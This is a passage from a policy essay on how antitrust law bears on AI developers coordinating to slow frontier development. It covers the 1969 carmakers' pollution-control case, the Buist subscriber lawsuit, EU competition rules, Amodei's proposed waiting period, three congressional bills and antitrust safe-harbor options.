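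### The carmakers' case

The closest precedent for a joint slowdown is a case the Justice Department filed in a federal court in California in January 1969 against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department accused them of conspiring since at least 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing equipment to reduce air pollution from cars.

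The carmakers had agreed in 1955 to share patents on pollution controls without charging royalties, and they presented this as a public service that would spread useful inventions quickly. The government alleged that the agreement instead slowed the development of pollution controls, because no company could gain an advantage by inventing something first. It also alleged that the companies had agreed to install new equipment only on dates they had chosen together. According to the government, they could have fitted a device that reduced fumes from the engine's crankcase to cars across the country for the 1962 model year, but agreed to wait until 1963.

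The carmakers allegedly made a similar agreement in 1964 to tell California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices from independent manufacturers, which triggered a legal requirement to fit exhaust controls to 1966 models, and the carmakers met it.

The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement prohibited them from agreeing to delay pollution controls, required them to license the relevant patents without charge, and restricted their exchanges of confidential information. It also limited their joint statements to regulators about emission standards. Because there was no trial, the court did not decide whether an agreement to delay a technology is illegal per se.

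AI developers would say their situation is the reverse, because the carmakers allegedly held back equipment that protected the public, whereas AI developers would hold back products to protect it. This difference would not matter under the per se rule but could matter a great deal under the rule of reason, although *Professional Engineers* limits how far a court can go in weighing it. The carmakers' case also gives some reason to distrust developers that want to set a common timetable. A regulator that hears the same estimate from every company cannot easily tell whether a faster or safer approach is possible, and California found out only because outsiders were building the equipment too.

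States, cities and farmers also sued the carmakers. In 1973 a federal appeals court rejected claims from farmers whose crops the smog had damaged, because their losses were outside the market in which the companies had allegedly restrained competition. Under this reasoning, people who buy AI services may have an antitrust claim if developers agree to slow down, but bystanders who fear an unsafe race have no such claim against developers for speeding up.

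### The September 2026 lawsuit

Four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, the first known lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement, on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing came out. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the division of SpaceX that makes the Grok chatbot. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements.

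The case is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

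Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September. Amodei called for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement in which employees of several leading developers referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

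The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. This is a sensible way to frame the case, because the law most clearly protects the conduct they leave unchallenged.

The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement. Four executives publicly supported the idea on the same day, which looks more like coordination than coincidence. But supporting a slowdown is different from committing to one, and the statements Huamani reported include no agreed speed, start date or trigger. The July statement was mostly a request to the government, and *Noerr* protects such requests. Amodei's essay helps both sides. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds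 of safety conversations", which suggests that the companies had not yet had those conversations, but also that he knew they might be illegal. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work, which the plaintiffs can present as a decision to go ahead anyway.

Subscribers would also have to prove that they lost something, which is difficult if the companies talked about slowing down and then carried on as before. A real pause could make that easier, so the lawsuit may make pausing riskier. When Anthropic delayed a training run in November, it acted alone as far as anyone knows, but a plaintiff could argue that it was carrying out its part of a September agreement. If the case survives the defendants' early attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages to check whether the delay was coordinated. No ruling had been publicly reported by 6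 December 2026.

### The view that existing law is flexible enough

Several lawyers and economists think developers already have considerable freedom to cooperate on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argued in September that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, and that several existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told the federal agencies that coordination on standards and safety testing is often good for competition.

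Felstead wants clearer protection but concedes much of this. He thinks rivals are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns by testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or building models together for safety research, and that courts would probably uphold most of this work under the rule of reason. Investigations also take a lot of time and money, so the agencies do not open them merely because competitors have worked together. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to share information with each other.

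An appeals court has also been willing to consider the social benefits of an agreement between competitors. In the late 1980s the Justice Department began investigating a group of elite universities that had agreed to offer any given student about the same financial aid. The universities said this let them spend their money on students who needed it instead of bidding for the most desirable ones. A lower court condemned the arrangement after a brief analysis. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the appeals court ordered a full rule-of-reason analysis and said that wider access to education could count in the universities' favour. Developers could make a similar argument for a pause, but the court considered it relevant that the universities were charities, whereas the developers are profit-making companies.

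Most of these arguments are about joint safety work, and a joint agreement to stop development is much harder to defend. CEI, another free-market think tank, quoted the antitrust expert Alden Abbott as saying that even a new safe harbor should not cover "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation". A naked agreement restricts competition without being part of a productive joint activity. Felstead also thought a formal pausing agreement could fall into this category. The optimists and pessimists therefore disagree less than they seem to, because they are often discussing different kinds of cooperation.

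Experts disagree mainly about arrangements in between. A recent executive order suggested giving the US government 30 days to examine new models. Suppose several developers want to give it longer, but each fears losing customers if it waits alone. Just Security's contributors thought antitrust fears would probably stop the companies from agreeing to wait together, and that public safety arguments do badly in court even under the rule of reason. They had helped develop a proposal to change the law, so they had some reason to emphasise the law's problems. A defender of existing law could answer that a short, fixed delay for a government safety check is very different from a cartel. Experts had not settled the matter by November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether coordinating the release of new capabilities for safety reasons should count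 as ordinary cooperation or need special protection.

### European competition law

Companies would not avoid the problem by moving the agreement to another country. European Union (EU) competition law applies to foreign companies whose agreements affect trade in the EU, and every leading American developer is almost certainly among them. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) explains how Article 101 of the EU's main economic treaty would apply to cooperation between AI companies. Companies that break the law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and can also face private claims.

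Article 101(1) prohibits agreements that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. When an agreement is harmful by its nature, regulators can condemn it for its object without proving any effect. Hua and Belfield's examples include agreements to limit output and agreements to pay a competitor to delay a product. Companies can break the law by reaching such an agreement even if they never carry it out.

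Article 101(3) allows an otherwise illegal agreement if the companies can prove that it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only the restrictions it needs, and leaves real competition in the market. A pause does not fit these conditions easily, because its purpose is to slow technical progress, at least for a while. Developers would have to argue that making progress safer counts as improving it. They could plausibly say that a joint restriction is necessary, because no company will stop alone. But a pause that includes every frontier developer may leave little competition, and any developer that stays out can overtake the others. Hua and Belfield advised companies to make cooperation wide enough to ease the race while leaving enough competition outside it, and to move researchers into safety work instead of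 shutting down their AI development.

They also warned that if one company publishes a commitment to stop competing and its rivals respond with their own, European regulators could treat the exchange as an agreement, because each company would then know more about what the others will do. The European Commission, which enforces the law, took a similar preliminary view in 2016 of shipping companies that announced price increases in advance. The statements of 12 September 2026 could raise the same concern in Europe.

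In July 2021, a few months after their paper came out, the Commission decided a case similar to the American carmakers' case. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The companies had agreed not to compete by making equipment that cleaned diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing or division of markets. European regulators have therefore recently treated an agreement to hold back a technology as a cartel, although in both this case and the American one, the technology would have protected the public.

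The Court of Justice of the EU has since narrowed another possible defence. It had sometimes allowed rules that restrict competition in pursuit of a legitimate public aim, such as the proper conduct of lawyers. In *European Superleague Company* (2023), it held that this defence is not available for agreements that restrict competition by object. If a pause were such an agreement, developers defending it on safety grounds would have to meet all four conditions of Article 101(3).

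The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are a little more encouraging. They generally allow companies to agree to follow precise requirements in binding international treaties, on matters such as child labour. A treaty that limited AI development might receive similar treatment. European law also exempts companies from Article 101 when national legislation leaves them no choice about how to behave, as the Court of Justice explained in *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997). But companies remain liable for agreeing to restrict competition if a government only encourages them to do so.

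## The case for a binding legal mandate

A legal mandate would bind companies that would never sign an agreement, and it would let public officials decide how much risk is acceptable. It would also remove most of the antitrust risk. By December 2026, several members of Congress and the head of one frontier developer had put forward proposals, most of which were better suited to blocking a dangerous model than to slowing development as a whole.

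### What a law can do that an agreement cannot

The least careful developer has the least reason to sign a private agreement to slow down, since it can gain ground while the others hold back. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, made a similar point about independent monitors inside AI companies, a smaller step than a slowdown. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called monitors one of the most promising suggestions, but thought legislation was necessary to make every company accept them.

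A law can also take away the reward for racing, though a fine may be too small to do it. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which a leading developer could treat as a cost of doing business. An order to stop selling or using a model is a much stronger deterrent because the company loses what it raced to build.

AI company executives currently decide how fast to go, and most of the people who would suffer from a bad decision have no say in it. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. In its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow.

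To get the antitrust benefit, Congress would have to let a regulator set each company's limit. If Congress only told the companies to agree on a common pace, they would probably also want an explicit antitrust exemption.

### Amodei's speed limit

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible federal law with five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
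2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check that a company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build more capable ones.
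5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would also govern the pace of frontier development more broadly.

Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use when a model posed an unacceptable risk. In June he had asked only for the power to block dangerous releases, which would not have stopped a company from using an unreleased model in its research.

The speed limit is the most original part of the proposal. After finishing a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models for a fixed period. Amodei suggested "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and would let a qualified agency increase the period substantially. A ban on all AI-assisted research would stop a lot of harmless work, because AI companies have used models for years to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently.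 Amodei wanted a line somewhere between such uses and what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, which involves no human intervention or understanding.

As worded, the rule would not stop a company from selling the new model during the wait or using it for safety research. Its researchers could also keep working with older models, so the delay would usually be shorter than the waiting period. Suppose the next model needs 12 units of research, and a company completes 2 units a month with its old model and 4 with its new one. Without a waiting period, the research takes three months. With a two-month wait, the company does 4 units with the old model and the other 8 with the new one, which takes four months altogether. The two-month wait has cost it one month. In general, if $w$ is the waiting period and $s$ is the speed of research with each model,

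$$\text{delay} = w\left(1 - \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

as long as the company could not finish the research during the wait. If the new model made research four times as fast as the old one did, the same two-month wait would cost a month and a half. The rule therefore has little effect on small improvements and more on large jumps, which are the ones that worry people most. It also limits how fast a chain of self-improvement can run. If each model has to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, the chain can have at most about six links a year, however clever the models become. With 90 days, it can have about four.

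The AI Futures Project thought this was promising but much too weak. Lifland reported that, in the group's modelling, a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five. These median estimates are very uncertain, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. If making superintelligence safe takes many years, as Lifland believes, a few months will not be enough. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this by letting an agency extend the wait. A one-year wait would be far stronger than the one Lifland modelled, but the agency would have to be willing to impose it, probably while companies complained about lost time.

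Anthropic said it would try a 14-day waiting period of its own, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggested for everyone. Supporters of a mandate would expect roughly this. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that waited 90 days alone could therefore lose most of its lead. But one would also expect a short trial from a company that wanted credit for restraint while giving up little.

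Lifland and Amodei disagreed about how to control the pace beyond the waiting period. Amodei saw more promise in blocking models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lifland preferred to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's approach requires someone to judge whether a model's safeguards have kept up with its abilities. Lifland thought the science of risk assessment was so immature that people would dispute these judgments. A cap on computing power is cruder, but an inspector can check it without judging how dangerous a model is.

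### Three bills in Congress

Three serious federal bills on frontier AI were under consideration by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that the bills share a basic structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department sets up a system for evaluating advanced models and the government can block dangerous ones. The bills would affect the pace of development very differently.

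| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A model is due for internal or external use, or poses a serious and immediate danger | A developer wants to release an advanced model | Evaluation shows that an advanced model is dangerous |
| **Who decides** | The Commerce Secretary on blocking and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on pace, with government evaluators doing the tests | A new Commerce regulator that relies on independent testers | A new Commerce regulator that relies on independent testers |
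| **Power to stop** | Block a release or issue an emergency halting order | Refuse approval for a release | Block a dangerous model, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| **Power to slow** | Require limits on capability growth or on inputs to development | None directly | None directly |
| **Timing** | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | Original bill introduced on 23 July 2026, revised by early December |
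| **Sponsors** | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system. The system would be strict for products, but a developer waiting for a licence could keep using the model in its own research. Lost sales would eventually leave the developer with less money for computing power, so licensing might slow development a little, but it would not directly limit AI-assisted research.

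The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that does. It would let CAISI, a testing centre inside the Commerce Department, make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues thought would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. This wording would allow both Amodei's waiting period and Lifland's cap on computing power, but it would not require CAISI to impose either or to slow AI development at all.

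The Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, described the bill more modestly. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy said it would give companies clear rules and have outsiders check their work. Jacobs emphasised civil penalties and the emergency power. None of the three sponsors mentioned slowing AI development in the release. This omission may make the bill easier to pass, but it would also make it harder for CAISI to claim later that Congress had wanted it to use the pacing power aggressively.

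The FRONTIER Act has the longest history of the three proposals. Republican Jay Obernolte led the original version with Lori Trahan but has not formally joined the revised one. Any of the three bills that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but they would still need either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and Trump opposes robust regulation.

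Other proposals are either much stronger or much weaker. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N*). The Office of Rep. Whitesides presented the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to the July statement by AI company employees. The act would only have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. Monitoring would not slow AI development, but regulators could hardly enforce a limit on capability growth without measuring it.

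At the state level, California lawmakers introduced a package on 7 December that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, so a state moratorium could matter a great deal, but companies might move the affected research elsewhere. Amodei wanted federal law to leave room for such state efforts. He wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws.

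### Asking a court to halt development

Some campaigners have gone to court instead. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had signed the September letter to the Senate, joined other nonprofits in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

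If the nonprofits won, the court's order would be a kind of mandate that did not need a vote in Congress. California's Unfair Competition Law lets judges order a company to stop an unfair practice. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify by spending staff time to counter the practice. The nonprofits may therefore be able to sue. Winning will be much harder, because Californian judges can decline to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy, such as whether to halt frontier AI. An order would cover only the companies sued, and a judge has no engineers on staff to test new models or decide when work can safely resume.

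Four of the five companies are also defendants in *Buist*, where subscribers accuse them of agreeing to develop AI too slowly. A law that set the pace of development would give them an answer to both groups of plaintiffs, so developers have a good commercial reason to want such a law.

### Whether a law can keep up

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. One measure of AI capability is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached about 27 hours. If that rate continued for 18 months, the length would double five times to about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work.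 Regulators could therefore write their first rules for models far weaker than the ones they would have to regulate.

The bill's emergency orders are a partial answer, since the Commerce Secretary could use them almost immediately. But Jacobs described them as a way to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger", and progress that outpaces safety research might never produce a single model that clearly fits that description. A better answer is to start different measures at different times. An agency needs time to hire testers and write safety standards, but Congress could write a 60-day waiting period into the law, effective the day the president signs it. Companies already know when they finish a model, but the rule would still need a workable definition of "significantly greater capabilities" and someone to check compliance.

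Congress can write bills quickly, but passing them may take longer. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how six members turned the core of a 269-page discussion draft into the original FRONTIER Act in seven weeks. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on that bill since its referral to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it.

Legal thresholds can also become outdated. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a model just over the threshold using about a ninth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model.

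Developers might also look for ways around the definitions, some of which the July bill addressed. It counted substantial later modifications towards the total, so a company could not stop just below the limit and finish the training afterwards. It also counted affiliates' spending together with the developer's own, which makes it harder to escape the stricter rules for large developers by splitting the company up. A company could try to avoid a waiting period by replacing one big improvement with ten small ones and arguing that none was significant. Regulators could respond by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

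Jacobs said the SAFE AI Act "is built to adapt" as technology changes. It would leave the standards to an agency, which can revise them faster than Congress can pass a new law. But that only works if the agency understands the models as well as the companies do. Embedded evaluators would help, because without them a developer could use a model in research before declaring it finished, and outsiders couldn't easily tell. OpenAI also proposed a stronger CAISI in June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), but wanted federal law to override state laws in return. If CAISI then turned out to be weak, the states would be unable to make up for it.

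### Developers in other countries

An American law cannot stop a company from training models in China. The July FRONTIER Act defined a developer as any entity in "interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a frontier model, so it might cover a Chinese company that sells to Americans. The United States could shut that company out of its market, but the company could keep training models and selling them elsewhere.

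Amodei replied that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agreed. He noted that Amodei backed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which aim to tighten controls on advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. Lifland doubted that America's lead was anywhere near long enough.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they have different mandates in mind. A waiting period that delays the automation of AI research by about two months might not use up America's lead over China, particularly if export controls also slow China down, but a mandate lasting years would. The objection about foreign competition is therefore weakest against the mildest proposals, which Lifland considers inadequate. A domestic law could still be a useful first step towards a longer slowdown, since a government that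 has already restrained its own companies has something to offer in international negotiations.

### Who would hold the power to halt

A government could abuse the power to stop dangerous models. It could favour one company by delaying its competitors, or threaten to block a model unless the developer changed its answers to political questions. Even if a court overturned an unjustified order six months later, the developer could already have fallen behind its competitors.

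Amodei wanted blocking decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also promised due process. Officials would then have to give reasons, which courts could review. But every extra step also makes it harder to stop a dangerous model, especially since the company would probably have better lawyers than the government.

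Another way to prevent abuse is to define the power narrowly, as Anthropic tried to do in a draft bill it circulated in October. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary on the website Bot Mutiny, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. That power would have been hard to misuse but almost useless for slowing AI development, because steadily accelerating research does not pose such an imminent risk on any particular day.

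Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Amodei's November essay asked for considerably more, which suggests that either Anthropic's position had changed or Amodei was willing to ask for more in public than the company's lobbyists were in private.

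Accountability also depends on who runs the implementing office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the July version, pointed out that the Commerce Secretary could appoint the under secretary in charge without Senate confirmation, although every other under secretary in the department needs it. The commentary attributed this to a drafting quirk and considered the job one of the most important in the world for regulating frontier AI. Requiring confirmation would be easy and would let senators ask how the nominee planned to use the power.

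Lifland supported a government power to block models, even though he expected many problems with it. He did not trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public's interest.

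## The case for an antitrust safe harbor

A government would have to do much less to create an antitrust safe harbor than to impose a mandate. It would only have to relax antitrust law for a specified kind of slowdown. Congress would not have to create a regulator, and officials would not have to decide how fast AI should advance. A government could set up a safe harbor sooner than a licensing system, although most of the protection it can offer quickly is weak.

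### Why permission might be enough

Several developers already say they want to slow down together. Anthropic made its conditional offer in June 2026. Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) that, after Amodei's September essay, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and Musk posted "Dario is right". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan. If these companies mean what they say, a mandate is a slow way to get them to do what they already want to do.

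Developers would still have to work out the terms. In its June essay, Anthropic noted that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Rivals cannot settle those points without detailed talks about unreleased models, which antitrust lawyers tell them to avoid. Felstead concluded that even if developers found a way to check on each other, Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against signing. In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, which Felstead quotes, Anthropic had already asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. Because that request predates the 2026 debate, it is less likely that developers invented the problem as an excuse for racing.

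There is less evidence that legal fear has changed what developers do. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released. Felstead (2026) suggested in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of antitrust scrutiny might be the reason, but a company has other reasons to keep an unreleased model away from its closest competitor, such as protecting trade secrets. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption also suggests that the law does not deter every kind of cooperation. The *Buist* lawsuit, which subscribers filed four days after that statement, has probably made lawyers more cautious.

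The argument from speed is stronger. A safe harbor would avoid a wait like the SAFE AI Act's 18 months, because developers and their auditors would do the testing and write the standards. The protection could start the day the government granted it. A safe harbor might also appeal to politicians who oppose new regulation, since it removes a legal obstacle without telling any company what to build.

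### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer admits the kind of evaluators that Amodei later wanted the law to require. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
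3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

The waiver applies to the second step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing "are legally challenging, and will require government support". He asked for a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations. Constantin reported that governments would only need to permit the talks, not take part in them, though Amodei thought government mediation would help. The first step needs no waiver, because a company can invite evaluators in by itself. In the third step, the main obstacle is distrust between states, which an antitrust waiver cannot reduce.

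The request covers only conversations, and only some of those about safety. It leaves open how long the waiver would last, who would supervise the talks, and whether the waiver would also protect any resulting agreement. The last question matters most. Talks are legally dangerous mainly because a court may treat them as evidence of an agreement. A waiver for the talks alone would let rivals design a slowdown but leave them liable for carrying it out.

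Seeking protection for the talks first could still be sensible. Officials can judge a specific agreement more easily than a general idea, and developers cannot present one until they have discussed it. But the limits on progress in Amodei's second step would eventually need much wider protection than the talks would. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

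An American waiver would not protect anyone in Europe. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, according to Constantin, and since then it has written only one soft safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors, which covers sustainability standards. The European Commission can still give companies informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance does not bind national courts.

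### What the available legal instruments would protect

American law offers several ways to protect cooperation between competitors. They differ most in whether they stop private lawsuits and whether they could cover an agreement to slow down.

| Instrument | What it provides | Effect on private lawsuits | Covers an agreement to slow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statutory exemption | Whatever Congress writes | Can bar them | Yes, if Congress says so |
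| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason and lower damages | Reduces what plaintiffs can win | Not without an amendment |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust claims | Gives companies a defence | Possibly |
| 2015 cyber threat exemption | Immunity for sharing threat information | Bars them for covered sharing | No |
| Justice Department business review letter | The department's current intentions on one plan | None | Only if the department approves the plan |
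| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC's view of one plan | None | Only if the FTC approves the plan |
| Revised agency guidelines | A general account of enforcement policy | None directly | Could explain when a pause is defensible |

Congress can make a new statutory exemption as broad or as narrow as it likes, and senators have already tried to add one for AI to the defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The temporary exemption Congress passed for universities after the *Brown University* case is a useful precedent. It let universities agree on common principles for awarding financial aid, provided that they admitted students without considering their ability to pay. In 2022, the year the exemption expired, former students sued a group of leading universities, alleging that some had favoured wealthy applicants and that the group had therefore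 never qualified. By early 2024, ten universities had agreed to pay a total of $284 million to settle.

The conditions in a safe harbor therefore give plaintiffs something to sue over. A developer can easily show whether an auditor has declared that a model failed a test, but it would have much more trouble proving that everyone who signed had a genuine safety purpose.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, protects joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the federal agencies in time can limit a plaintiff's award to actual rather than treble damages. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, since the law covers activities such as testing prototypes and exchanging research findings. A pause could not qualify, because the law excludes agreements that restrict output.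 It also generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a pause would.

Felstead proposed an amendment to cover output restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk. The restrictions would need a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, and a transparent process with a time limit and a way to review decisions.

Even this partial protection could change a company's decision. In the earlier example with two developers, an agreement gave each a one-in-ten chance of a legal loss of 15, for an expected loss of 1.5. If the whole loss came from treble damages, limiting the award to actual damages would reduce it to 5 and the expected loss to 0.5. An agreement that both sides kept would then be worth 2.5 to each, compared with 2 from racing. Applying the rule of reason would probably also make the developers less likely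 to lose in court.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps the national defence. The president must first find that conditions may directly threaten the national defence, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones. Federal officials oversee the meetings, and an agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

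Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act are probably the strongest tool available without a new law. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a model capable of breaking into those systems could plausibly threaten. But the government has mainly used these agreements to get more of something, such as ships or masks, so a plaintiff could argue that Congress never meant the law to help companies produce less.

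It also depends on a president who thinks the danger is real. In September 2026, President Trump said he was unconcerned about AI risks, according to Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*

Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats, or ways to defend against them, for cybersecurity purposes. This exemption could cover a warning that a model had started attacking outside systems. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the wording already covers some sharing of safety research, but would prefer Congress to mention AI expressly.

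The act does not cover a slowdown. It expressly does not permit competitors to exchange information about "future competitive planning", a phrase that fairly describes telling a rival when you will stop training. The act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse in October 2025, then revived it for a limited time.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said jointly that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress still passed the antitrust exemption for such sharing the following year. Guidance for AI developers can also come first, but they may still want a statute.

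**Business review letters and advisory opinions.** A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The answer can come quickly in an emergency, as in spring 2020, when the department took about a week to approve medical suppliers' plan to work with the government on distributing protective equipment. The FTC offers a similar service through advisory opinions. It can withdraw an opinion, but it promises not to act against a company for what the company did in good faith before the withdrawal, as long as the company disclosed all the facts and stopped promptly when told to.

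Neither answer binds states or private plaintiffs, and the Justice Department can change its position. Asking is also risky, because the request describes in writing an agreement to restrict output. If officials refused to approve the plan, plaintiffs would have that description when they investigated the companies' later conduct.

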